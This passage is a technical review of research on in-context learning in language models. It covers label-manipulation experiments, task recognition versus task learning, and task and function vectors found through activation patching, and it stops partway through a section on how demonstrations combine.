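# In-context learning in language models: one ability or several mechanisms?

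## What in-context learning is and what it would mean for it to be one ability

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from information in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers that training sets. A user types a few worked examples and then a new case, and the model continues the text with an answer. Each worked input-output pair is a demonstration, and the new case at the end is the query. A short prompt of this kind might read:

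```
France -> Paris
Japan -> Tokyo
Peru ->
```

A capable model continues with "Lima". That word appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model must already have the fact from its training text. The demonstrations only settle which fact to give: the capital, not the currency or the continent. Now take a prompt that sorts film reviews under invented labels:

```
A joy from start to finish -> foo
I walked out after an hour -> bar
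The best thing I have seen all year ->
```

The answer is "foo", and a model can't get it from general knowledge alone, because only this prompt links "foo" to praise. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, an overview of early research, describes experiments with labels like these, in which a model can succeed only by using the pairs in the prompt. But the model encountered the difference between praise and complaint many times in training, so the prompt only has to provide new names for them.

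### The original definition

The usual definition of in-context learning comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who presented OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They describe two nested loops. In the outer loop, training on a huge body of text adjusts the model's weights, and the model acquires a broad set of skills. In the inner loop, which they call in-context learning, the model applies those skills to a single prompt to "rapidly adapt to or recognize the desired task".

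The "or" in that phrase separates two cases. Adapting to a task suggests that the model gains an ability it lacked, while recognising one suggests that it already had the ability and the prompt only activated it. Brown and colleagues write in a footnote that their terms should not imply either one, and later in the paper they place the two possibilities on a spectrum, with different tasks perhaps at different points. They thought GPT-3 probably learned to unscramble words from the prompt, but must have learned to translate during training.

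Their definition also covered more than demonstrations. They tested GPT-3 "few-shot", typically with 10 to 100 demonstrations, but also "one-shot" and "zero-shot", the last with only a plain-language instruction. Later work has both narrowed and broadened the term. *Nested Learning* (2025) objects that formal work narrowed a definition that fits any language model to one kind of network with one kind of training. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) broaden it in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* to include any real use of earlier text to improve later predictions, even working out which noun a pronoun refers to. They also point out that most research on mechanisms has looked only at prompts with demonstrations, which on their view are a fairly small part of the subject.

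### How a transformer produces the next token

Practically all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. From there the picture that most researchers use is the one Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every position in the text has a running vector of its own, the residual stream. The text passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds its output to the running vector. Leaving aside some rescaling along the way, the vector at the end is a plain sum:

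final vector = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all feed-forward layers

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and every earlier one, so information moves only forward through the text. The weights add up to 1. The head then takes a weighted average of what it extracts from those positions and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. At the last arrow of the capital-city prompt, for instance, a head might put 0.7 of its weight on "Peru", so that most of what it adds there is information about Peru. Each layer has several heads working in parallel.

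Feed-forward layers do the rest of the processing and treat each position separately, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) notes in its review of the architecture. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the model has succeeded, "Lima" has the highest probability.

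Only attention heads carry information from one position to another, so whatever the model takes from the demonstrations must reach the query's answer through them. Researchers looking for mechanisms have therefore mostly studied heads. Their work is easier because the model adds each component's output to a running sum, so they can remove or replace one term and let the rest of the computation run.

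Researchers have proposed three main accounts of what happens to the demonstrations along the way:

- Copying: an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next, so that a second "The cat" tends to bring back "sat".
- Task vectors: the model condenses the task into a vector, roughly "give the capital", which makes it do the task even when a researcher adds that vector to a prompt without demonstrations.
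- Recognition of known tasks: the model works out from the demonstrations which of the tasks it met in training it now faces.

The idea of recognition goes back at least to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), whose *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* treats in-context learning as inferring a hidden concept that the examples share. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning “Learns” In-Context*, call this task recognition and distinguish it from task learning, which means picking up a new input-output mapping from the pairs in the prompt. Recognition is something a model's mechanisms accomplish, so it isn't quite a rival to copying or task vectors, which are mechanisms themselves. A task vector could be the form in which the model represents a recognised task as it processes the prompt.

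### Two measures under one name

Researchers have used "in-context learning" to refer to two very different measurements. Before asking which mechanism explains in-context learning, we have to decide which measurement the mechanism is supposed to explain.

Few-shot accuracy is the share of queries that a model answers correctly after a few demonstrations. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) use ten demonstrations and one query per prompt, with 100 prompts for each task. Few-shot accuracy also counts queries that the model could have answered without the demonstrations. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Brown and colleagues measured 71.2 percent for GPT-3 with many demonstrations and 64.3 percent with none, so the demonstrations added about seven percentage points.

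The other measure is the token-loss difference, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. A model's loss on a token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means a better prediction. The measure compares the loss on the 50th token of a text with the loss on the 500th, averaged over many texts. If a model gives the right token a probability of 10 percent at position 50 and 15 percent at position 500, the losses are 2.30 and 1.90 nats, a difference of about 0.4 nats.

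That is close to the real value. Olsson and colleagues found less than 0.15 nats very early in training and roughly 0.4 soon afterwards, and the figure then stayed put, for models of many sizes. (They subtracted the other way round and called the result the in-context learning score; Yin and Steinhardt flipped the sign and proposed the plainer name to prevent confusion.)

The token-loss difference doesn't require a task. By the 500th token of a novel, a model has had the chance to pick up the characters' names, the setting and the author's habits, all of which lower the loss. Olsson and colleagues chose the measure for this generality, and acknowledged that it doesn't isolate any specific behaviour. The measure is also relative, so a model that improves by the same amount at both positions shows no change. Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling attention heads can affect the token-loss difference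 and few-shot accuracy differently, which suggests that the two measures don't track the same underlying ability.

### Abilities as constructs

Neither number is the ability itself. Psychologists have long faced the same problem in measuring intelligence and personality, and they call the trait behind the scores a construct. A capability construct is an ability that nobody observes directly, but that people infer from test scores and use to explain or predict them. Kearns (2026) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care more about whether a system can do mathematics than about its score on a particular mathematics benchmark.

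One way to check that a test measures what it is meant to measure is to see whether it agrees with other tests of the same thing and not with tests of different things. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) takes this check from psychology. If few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference both measured one ability, they should rise and fall together. But that agreement wouldn't be enough to show that they measure one ability. When Kearns examined statistical models that distil many benchmark scores into a few underlying capabilities, the dominant "capability" appeared to be a stand-in for the size of the language model. Larger models tend to do better on all kinds of tests, so their scores correlate whether or not a single ability explains them.

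A deeper disagreement is about what a construct is. Freiesleben (2026) compares three positions in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. The psychologist Denny Borsboom defends the causal account, on which the construct must exist and differences in it must cause differences in scores. On the nomological account of Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations to other constructs and to observable results, so the meaning of "reasoning" depends partly on how reasoning scores correlate with memory scores. The inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane leaves aside whether the construct exists and is about whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score.

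Freiesleben favours the nomological account for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways. A defender of the causal account can reply that researchers are now finding mechanisms inside models, and that these could be the attribute. Freiesleben finds this reply unconvincing so far, since the known mechanisms mostly cover narrow behaviours such as addition. In-context learning looks like a fairer test of the reply than reasoning, because it is broad and researchers have specific candidate mechanisms for it that they can switch off or move.

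### Taking parts out and putting them in

Ablation means disabling a component to see how the model's performance changes. A crude method replaces the component's output with zeros, but later layers may then receive a sum unlike any in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Yin and Steinhardt instead replace a head's output with its average over many prompts, which removes the head's contribution specific to the current prompt. They also disable equal numbers of randomly chosen heads, because losing any tenth of its heads could hurt a model. If performance drops much more than it does with random heads, that is good evidence that the model relied on the disabled component. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, since other heads may have compensated.

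Activation patching copies an activation, which is any vector the model computes on its way to an answer, from one run of the model into another. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes three runs. The first uses a normal prompt and stores the activations, the second uses an altered prompt, and the third repeats the altered prompt with a stored activation in place of the new one. Suppose the altered prompt pairs countries with the wrong capitals, and the model gives the correct answer, "Lima", a probability of 5 percent. If patching in a single head's output from the normal prompt raises this to 30 percent, that output carries information about the task that the altered prompt did not supply.

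Researchers use an argument from the study of brain damage to infer from such results how many abilities there are. In a single dissociation, damage to part A harms task 1 but not task 2. This is weak evidence for two systems, because task 1 may just be harder and so suffer first from any damage. A double dissociation adds the reverse case, in which damage to part B harms task 2 but not task 1. A difference in difficulty can't easily explain both results.

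In one laboratory game, players learn to forecast rain or shine from sets of cards, each of which predicts the outcome with a certain probability. Patients with Parkinson's or Huntington's disease do poorly at it, according to *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding*, while patients with amnesia showed no deficit for at least the first 50 rounds. *Asking the right questions*, a paper on the logic of such studies, cites some evidence that learning categories with an explicit rule does depend on the medial temporal lobe, the region whose damage causes amnesia. The same paper warns that inferring two systems from such a contrast assumes that they do not normally interact, and that a damaged brain may do a task differently from a healthy one.

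Those warnings also apply to transformers, where later heads work on a sum that earlier heads have contributed to. In other ways a model is much easier to study than a patient, since a researcher can disable exactly one head, restore it and try the next. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that this approach can distinguish between parts of a model. Damage to feed-forward layers produced vague or formulaic text that drifted away from the prompt, while damage to attention produced different symptoms. These results are about language in general rather than in-context learning.

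Dissociations have led researchers to divide a construct before. After surgery on both medial temporal lobes to treat epilepsy, a patient known as H.M. could not form memories of new experiences, but could still learn new skills such as drawing while looking in a mirror. *Learning to remember* recounts that researchers did not at first see what this implied, because they regarded motor memory as a special and less cognitive case. They then found intact skills in amnesic patients across a wide range of tasks, and stopped thinking of memory as a single thing.

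In-context learning may or may not turn out the same way. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) notes that some researchers have described it as a single procedure and others as a set of strategies. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) call it a mixture of algorithms in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. But one ability can depend on several mechanisms, just as a car needs both an engine and a gearbox to drive. If researchers find several mechanisms at work when a model learns from its prompt, this could mean that in-context learning is several abilities, that it is one ability whose working parts have been found, or that the construct needs a new definition.

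## Altering the prompt: recognising a known task and learning a new one

Researchers can learn about in-context learning without looking inside the model. They change the demonstrations, keep the query the same and count how many answers the model still gets right. If accuracy barely drops when they remove a feature of the prompt, the model didn't much need that feature.

### Do the labels have to be correct?

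Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. In some prompts they replaced the correct labels with ones drawn at random from the same set, so that a rave review might be labelled "negative". In nearly every case, this lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

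Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the demonstrations' inputs with sentences from an unrelated body of text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. When Min and colleagues left only the inputs or only the labels, the models did about as badly as with no demonstrations, or worse. On their view, demonstrations mainly convey what the text looks like, which answers are possible and how to lay them out. They wrote that if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels, language models "do not learn new tasks at test time". They also offered a looser definition that counts adapting to the format and the possible answers as learning.

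Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) soon replied in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that the averages hid large differences between datasets. They fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels and called its slope the sensitivity. Over 17 datasets the slope was about 0.31 in their set-up, so a prompt with half its labels wrong would lose roughly 15 points. On one hate-speech dataset it reached 0.815. The models could barely do many of the low-sensitivity datasets anyway, so they had little accuracy to lose. Part of the effect arose because wrong labels also change the proportions of the labels when one is much more common than the other. But when Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels in such datasets, a good deal of sensitivity remained (0.19 for one model and 0.31 for another).

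Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, used a harsher test, reversing every label. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations would do worse than chance. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent to 22.5 percent; it would have scored 9.7 percent if it had reversed every answer. Small models hardly changed their answers, and even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance. Model size also mattered when the labels were words such as "foo" and "bar", with small models losing far more accuracy than large ones.

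Training models to follow instructions raised the smallest PaLM model's accuracy on "foo" and "bar" by 9.6 points. But the instruction-tuned models never fell below chance on reversed labels, whereas ordinary PaLM models went as low as 31 percent. So a model can get better at using new labels while becoming less likely to follow reversed ones. Performance on reversed labels depends on both the prompt's influence and the strength of the model's habits, and a model can fail to follow the prompt because those habits are strong.

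Accuracy is also a blunt measure. If the right answer is "positive", a model that gives it a probability of 95 percent with correct labels and 60 percent with random ones is counted as right both times. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore looked at the probabilities. When a model could do a task, random labels almost always lowered the probability it gave to the right answer, and the effect grew with the number of demonstrations. They also built a task that could not have been in any model's training data, which was to identify who wrote each message in a private exchange between two of the researchers. All but one of the models they tested beat chance. The models may well have learned about writing styles in general during training, but only the demonstrations could link these styles to these people,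 so this counts as learning even on the strict definition.

Kossen and colleagues found that when labels were reversed, models of all sizes shifted towards the new labels but stayed less certain than with normal ones, even with as many demonstrations as the prompt could hold. They say this contradicts the claim of Wei and colleagues that large models override what they learned in training and small ones do not. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as overriding. Wei and colleagues accept an accuracy of 22.5 percent, while Kossen and colleagues require the model to become as certain of the new labels as it was of the old.

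All these experiments used models that are now several generations old, but they do establish that labels matter. Min and colleagues' result holds best for fairly small models that are given few demonstrations and scored only on the number of right answers.

### Measuring recognition and learning separately

By 2023 there was good evidence that models rely on what they already know, and also that they use the pairs. Pan and colleagues set out to measure the two separately. Task recognition, in their sense, means working out the task from the inputs and the labels, without using which label goes with which input, and then answering from knowledge gained in training. In symbols, a model that relies only on recognition satisfies:

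p(answer | query, pairs) = p(answer | query, inputs, labels)

Shuffling the labels among the inputs would make no difference to such a model. For task learning, a shuffle would be fatal.

They compared three kinds of prompt. Here is a sentiment prompt with correct labels:

```
The cast is superb. The sentiment is positive
Two hours I will never get back. The sentiment is negative
I laughed until I cried. The sentiment is positive
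The plot makes no sense. The sentiment is negative
A quiet triumph. The sentiment is
```

For the random condition, a coin toss decides each label:

```
The cast is superb. The sentiment is negative
Two hours I will never get back. The sentiment is negative
I laughed until I cried. The sentiment is positive
The plot makes no sense. The sentiment is positive
A quiet triumph. The sentiment is
```

Half the labels are now wrong, so the pairs are no guide to what "positive" means. The wording still gives the task away, and "positive" still counts as the right answer. The abstract condition removes that wording and uses labels that mean nothing by themselves:

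```
The cast is superb.
Label: 1
Two hours I will never get back.
Label: 0
I laughed until I cried.
Label: 1
The plot makes no sense.
Label: 0
A quiet triumph.
Label:
```

The right answer is now "1". Pan and colleagues drew a new assignment of symbols for every prompt because they found that even digits aren't neutral, with "0" leaning towards negative.

A model that could only recognise tasks would do well with correct and random labels but perform at chance with abstract ones. A model that could only learn from the example pairs, with no prior knowledge of what "positive" means, would do well with correct and abstract labels but perform at chance with random ones. Real models fall somewhere in between, and comparing their results across the three types of label is meant to show how much of each ability they have.

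The experiment used 16 classification datasets, which covered sentiment, hate speech, topic, stance, and whether one sentence follows from another or paraphrases it. The models tested were from the GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion) families. Each prompt had 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations.

Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. With 8 demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points above chance, and the smallest OPT model about 5. With abstract labels, small models did poorly and gained almost nothing from extra demonstrations, while large models improved steeply. With 16 demonstrations, OPT-66B and the largest GPT-3 model did as well on abstract labels as on correct ones. With 32, the largest models did much better on abstract labels than on random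 ones. LLaMA-65B also improved on abstract labels, but didn't reach its score on correct labels.

This explains much of the earlier disagreement. Most of Min and colleagues' models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and small models given few demonstrations are only slightly more accurate with correct labels than with random ones. As models grow, accuracy improves with correct labels but not with random ones.

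Model size changes one score but not the other, a pattern known in research on brain damage as a single dissociation. This does not establish that there are two abilities, because a difference in difficulty could also explain it. Pan and colleagues themselves think recognising a familiar task is easier than learning a new mapping. Their results for different tasks fit this explanation, because abstract-label accuracy grew faster with size on sentiment than on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

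### Do the two compete during training?

Better evidence would be a change that helps recognition and hurts learning, and another that does the reverse. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, looked for such changes during training. They used models of up to 12 billion parameters whose developers had released checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training. They measured accuracy with random labels and with abstract labels at 16 of these checkpoints and at the final one. They counted competition whenever one score rose by more than a percentage point between neighbouring checkpoints and the other fell by more than a point.

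They found competition in every model, in 56 percent of the intervals for MiniCPM-2B and 37.5 percent for Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B. But two unrelated scores that fluctuate at random also move in opposite directions about half the time. The figures also depend on the number of checkpoints. With 8, 16 and 32 checkpoints, the share for Pythia-6.9B rose from 12.5 to 37.5 to 53 percent, while the share for MiniCPM-2B fell from 62.5 to 37.5 percent.

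Wang and colleagues also measured the intensity of the competition by dividing the loss in one score by the gain in the other. Models with more intense competition tended to have lower few-shot accuracy at the end of training (a correlation of −0.59). But in the Pythia family, intensity mostly fell as models got larger, and larger models are usually more accurate. Size may therefore explain both the lower intensity and the higher accuracy. Kearns similarly suspected that size was behind the dominant "capability" in benchmark scores.

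Their last experiment combined two checkpoints of one small model, Pythia-1B. They gave a random-label prompt to the checkpoint that did best with random labels and an abstract-label prompt to the one that did best with abstract labels, then took a weighted average of the two checkpoints' probabilities. This scored 56.3 percent, against 44.6 for the final Pythia-1B alone and 51.7 for Pythia-12B. But in the control, two randomly chosen checkpoints scored 52.7, so most of the gain came from averaging two predictions from different prompts, and only the last few points came from picking the specialists. The experiment is therefore fairly weak evidence for two complementary abilities that compete during training, although such competition is possible.

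### Copying from a similar demonstration

A model could also find the demonstration that most resembles the query and repeat its label, without recognising or learning the task. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) put whether the model recognises the task on one axis and whether the prompt contains a demonstration similar to the query on the other.

They judged recognition by looking inside the model. They took the vector at a demonstration's label in each layer, converted it into scores for every word in the vocabulary, and checked how high a word for the task ranked. The recognition score is 1 divided by that word's best rank in any layer. In a prompt about capital cities, "capital" ranked first at layer 17, for a score of 1. When they replaced the cities with "foo" and "bar", the score dropped to about 0. By this measure, models recognised the task in datasets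 on film-review sentiment, capitals and the colours of objects, but not in datasets that sort questions by type or messages by emotion.

For the other axis they planted the query itself among the demonstrations, sometimes with a wrong label, and compared this with prompts that had no similar demonstration. They tested eight models of up to 40 billion parameters:

| | Similar demonstration in the prompt | No similar demonstration |
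|---|---|---|
| **Model recognises the task** | Uses its own knowledge and the similar demonstration; a wrong label there lowers accuracy, and smaller models are more likely to copy it | Uses its own knowledge; demonstrations after the first add little |
| **Model doesn't recognise the task** | Copies the label of the similar demonstration, large models especially | Tends to repeat the label of the first demonstration |

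These results suggest another explanation for Pan and colleagues' curves. A prompt with more demonstrations is more likely to include one that resembles the query, and Zhao and colleagues found that larger models were better at spotting it. Both trends would raise accuracy with abstract labels even if the model never worked out a general rule. The task learning that Pan and colleagues describe may therefore include a good deal of relying on the most similar demonstration.

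One weakness is that an exact duplicate of the query is an extreme form of similarity, and ordinary prompts rarely contain one. Another is that the measure of recognition depends on the researcher choosing the right word. A model might represent well the task of sorting questions without "question" ranking high in any layer.

### Tests on newer models

Abstract labels leave the inputs readable. Anyone who sees four film reviews marked 0 and 1 will suspect that the numbers stand for bad and good, and a model may make the same link. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) therefore kept the labels and disguised the inputs. They replaced some of the words in every text with unrelated ones, so that "love" might become "today". In one version each word always got the same replacement, so the model could in principle decode the text. In the other, the replacement was chosen at random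 for each occurrence, so there was no code to learn. They measured learning as the difference in accuracy between the two versions.

With 20 demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.3 percent on Amazon reviews with the consistent cipher and 64.7 with the inconsistent one. Across four models and four datasets, scores were higher with the consistent cipher in 13 of 16 comparisons, usually by less than 6 points. On the Amazon reviews, Llama 3.1 8B's gap grew from 4.7 points with 5 demonstrations to 10.1 with 50. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that learning improves with more demonstrations. But the gap was no larger in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 8-billion one, contrary to what their results would suggest. The two tests may measure different kinds of learning. A model could also benefit from a consistent cipher without decoding it, by learning that "today" often appears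 in positive reviews.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested reversed labels again, on eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5 percent on film reviews when the labels were correct and 47.4 percent when they were reversed. It followed the reversed labels about half the time, much as the largest GPT-3 model did in 2023.

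Krishna Kumar draws a stronger conclusion, that models of this size cannot adopt reversed labels from a few demonstrations, and supports it with an "override rate" of zero. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model, however well it followed the prompt. The accuracy figures show only that eight demonstrations disrupted the model's usual labelling without getting it to adopt the reversed labels.

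*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports better results for small models. It tests transformers, state-space models (which replace attention with a running summary of the text) and hybrids of the two. On tasks that depend on understanding a given text, all of them learned reversed labels to some extent, including two models with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. Transformers gained the most from extra demonstrations. Since even models without attention can do some of this, the behaviour alone doesn't identify a particular mechanism.

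The main patterns have held up in these newer tests, but the role of model size is more doubtful. None of the tests used a model above 70 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about today's strongest systems.

### Why two scores need not mean two mechanisms

Suppose a model rates each possible label with a single formula:

score = what training suggests + w × support from the demonstrations

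With random labels, the support from the demonstrations roughly cancels out, so the model relies on its training. With abstract labels, training provides no information about "0" or "1", so the model relies only on the demonstrations. If the weight w grows with the size of the model, accuracy with random labels stays much the same while accuracy with abstract labels climbs, as Pan and colleagues found. One could call this a single procedure with two inputs or two mechanisms whose outputs the model adds together, and the model's answers fit both descriptions equally well. Bayesian theories likewise derive both modes from one rule.

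Neither condition isolates its component. Random labels might mislead a strong model because it pays attention to the pairs. Kossen and colleagues point out that a capable model could notice that the answers in a prompt are random and give random answers itself. The flat curve for random labels might then hide two opposite trends, with larger models better at recognising the task but also more easily misled by wrong labels.

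Another problem with the abstract condition is that it both removes the sentence that names the task and replaces the labels, so a drop in accuracy could come from either change. The prompt is also unusual, because lists of texts marked with digits are much rarer in ordinary writing than reviews that say "positive". A small model may fail because the format is unfamiliar, even if it could learn a new mapping in a more natural setting. The results give some support for this, since models did better with letters and numbers than with symbols such as "@" and "#". Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because letters and numbers are more common in training text.

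They also concede that a model might handle abstract labels by matching the pattern in the demonstrations to a concept it already has, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition. This could easily happen with the sentiment prompt, which only gives new names to a familiar distinction, as the "foo" and "bar" reviews do. The model might still use different parts for such a prompt than for recognising an ordinary sentiment task. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) approaches this question by disabling the attention heads associated with task recognition and those associated with task learning.

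## Transplanting activations: how a task is carried by a vector

It is hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether it recognised a task or learned it, so researchers have looked for a representation of the task inside the model. If a few pairs of opposites make the model form an internal representation of "give the opposite", then copying that representation into the model's activations as it processes a prompt without demonstrations should make it give opposites.

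### Moving one vector between prompts

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, ran this test with the vector in the residual stream at the last arrow of the prompt. For antonyms, the first prompt might be:

```
hot -> cold
tall -> short
early -> late
rich ->
```

They ran the model on a prompt like this and stored the arrow's vector after a certain layer. They then ran it on a second prompt that contained only a query, such as "big ->". At the same layer, they replaced the arrow's vector with the stored one and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the model answers "small", the stored vector must have carried the task, because nothing else in the second prompt indicates that the answer should be an opposite.

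The first prompt has to end in a different query. If it ended in "big", the vector might already contain "small", and the transplant would move the answer instead of the task. With this precaution, one can describe in-context learning as two steps:

θ = A(demonstrations)

answer = f(query, θ)

The early layers (A) turn the demonstrations into a task vector θ, and the later layers (f) apply it to the query.

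Hendel and colleagues tested seven open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on 18 tasks with single-token answers, such as translating a word or naming the next letter of the alphabet. They tried the transplant at different layers and used the layer that worked best, which was an intermediate one in every model. With the vector, the models retained about 80 to 90 percent of their few-shot accuracy, while the query alone gave them 10 to 20 percent. On antonyms, LLaMA 13B scored 19 percent with the query alone, 74 percent with the vector and 80 percent with the demonstrations. Despite the high averages, the vector failed in some cases. On English-to-Spanish translation, for example, the smallest model scored 26 percent with the vector and 76 percent with the demonstrations.

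*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses this comparison to define a task vector as having formed when it gives better accuracy than the bare query and comes close to normal few-shot accuracy.

In a normal prompt, the later layers could still use the demonstrations directly. To find out how much they do, Hendel and colleagues left the demonstrations of one task in the prompt and transplanted the vector of another. The model mostly followed the vector. When the demonstrations put verbs in the past tense and the vector came from a task that added "-ing", the model produced the "-ing" form 95 percent of the time. When the demonstrations picked the last item of a list and the vector came from picking the first, the model picked the first 78 percent of the time.

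They also converted some task vectors into scores for words. In LLaMA 13B, the top 20 words for the French-to-English translation vector included "English" and "translate", although neither was in the prompt. The same conversion in Pythia 12B gave mostly single letters and words like "the", so a vector can carry a task even when its top words don't describe that task.

### Finding the heads that carry the task

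Every earlier component adds to the residual stream, so moving the whole vector doesn't reveal which component put the task there. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) traced the task to a small number of attention heads. One example is the antonym task in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads.

1. Run the model on many antonym prompts that it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token. The individual words largely cancel out, and what the prompts have in common remains.
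2. Make new prompts in which the outputs are shuffled, so that "hot" goes with "short" and "tall" with "late". The model is now less likely to answer "big" with "small".
3. Run a shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1.
4. Record how much the probability of the correct answer changes. If "small" rises from 20 to 26 percent, the head scores 0.06 on this prompt.
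5. Repeat this for every head, and average its scores over many prompts and tasks. Take the ten heads with the highest averages and add up their mean outputs on antonym prompts. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.
6. Add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

In symbols, the score of a head on one shuffled prompt is

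score = P(correct answer | head's output replaced by its task average) − P(correct answer)

and the function vector for a task is

v(task) = sum over the top heads of each head's average output on that task

The top heads are the same for every task, but their average outputs differ between tasks, so each task gets its own vector. These FV heads lie mostly in the early-middle layers of GPT-J and attend mainly to the demonstrations' outputs, such as "cold" and "short". Induction heads can show a similar attention pattern, but Todd and colleagues found that some FV heads don't show it on other texts with repeated tokens. The team used more heads in larger models, up to 100 of the 5,120 in the largest Llama 2.

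They collected over 40 tasks and focused on six: antonyms, capitalising a word, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. The table gives average accuracy on these six, in percent.

| Model | Query alone | Query alone, with vector | Shuffled demonstrations | Shuffled demonstrations, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
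| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so 57.5 percent means that GPT-J, using the vector, answered a little over half of the queries it could answer with a normal prompt. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J reached 46.1 percent and Llama 2 74.2 percent with only the vector and the query.

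A function vector works much better when the prompt includes shuffled demonstrations. These still show the layout and the range of possible answers, both of which Min and colleagues found to matter, so the vector doesn't seem to replace everything that demonstrations provide.

With no demonstrations, GPT-J scored 48.2 percent on antonyms when given the function vector, which is built from ten attention heads. Adding the average of the entire residual stream from the same kind of prompt gave only 24.3 percent, presumably because that average also contains much that has nothing to do with opposites.

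The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', with a word in place of x, GPT-J produced the antonym 1.5 percent of the time without the vector and 55.2 percent with it. With the vector, it also produced antonyms 52.7 percent of the time after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", so the vector can override a prompt that explicitly asks for a synonym.

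How the vector does this is less clear, but it seems to do more than make likely answers more probable. That explanation would fit the plural vector, which decodes into plural nouns. But the antonym vector decodes into "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate", which suggest opposition more than particular answers. To test the explanation, Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that decode into the same top 100 words with the same relative probabilities. The substitute for antonyms scored only 4.8 percent.

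The vector can't be a fixed step from a word to its opposite either. If adding v turned every word into its opposite, adding it to "hot" would give "cold", and adding it again would give "hot". Then 2v = 0, so v would be zero. Atkinson and Harsha (2024), in the course notes *In-context Learning*, cite such circular mappings, and the sharp drop in effect when researchers add the vector in late layers, as evidence that function vectors do more than shift a word's representation. Both suggest that the vector triggers further processing in later layers.

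Some function vectors even combine by arithmetic. Suppose the task is to give the capital of the last country in a list. Todd and colleagues built a vector for it from three simpler tasks:

last capital = last item + capital of first item − first item

GPT-J scored 60 percent with this sum, 15 percent with the vector taken directly from prompts for the full task, and 32 percent with ten demonstrations. Choosing an item and converting it may therefore be separate steps that the model can recombine. But this vector arithmetic often fails. When the task was to give the antonym of the last word, GPT-J scored 7 percent with the sum, compared with 25 percent with ten demonstrations.

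### How the demonstrations add up

A function vector could depend on one favoured demonstration or on all of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, took vectors from single prompts instead of averages. They let the last token attend to only one demonstration and the query, computed the vector, and did the same for each demonstration in turn. They then fitted the normal vector as a weighted sum:

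v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

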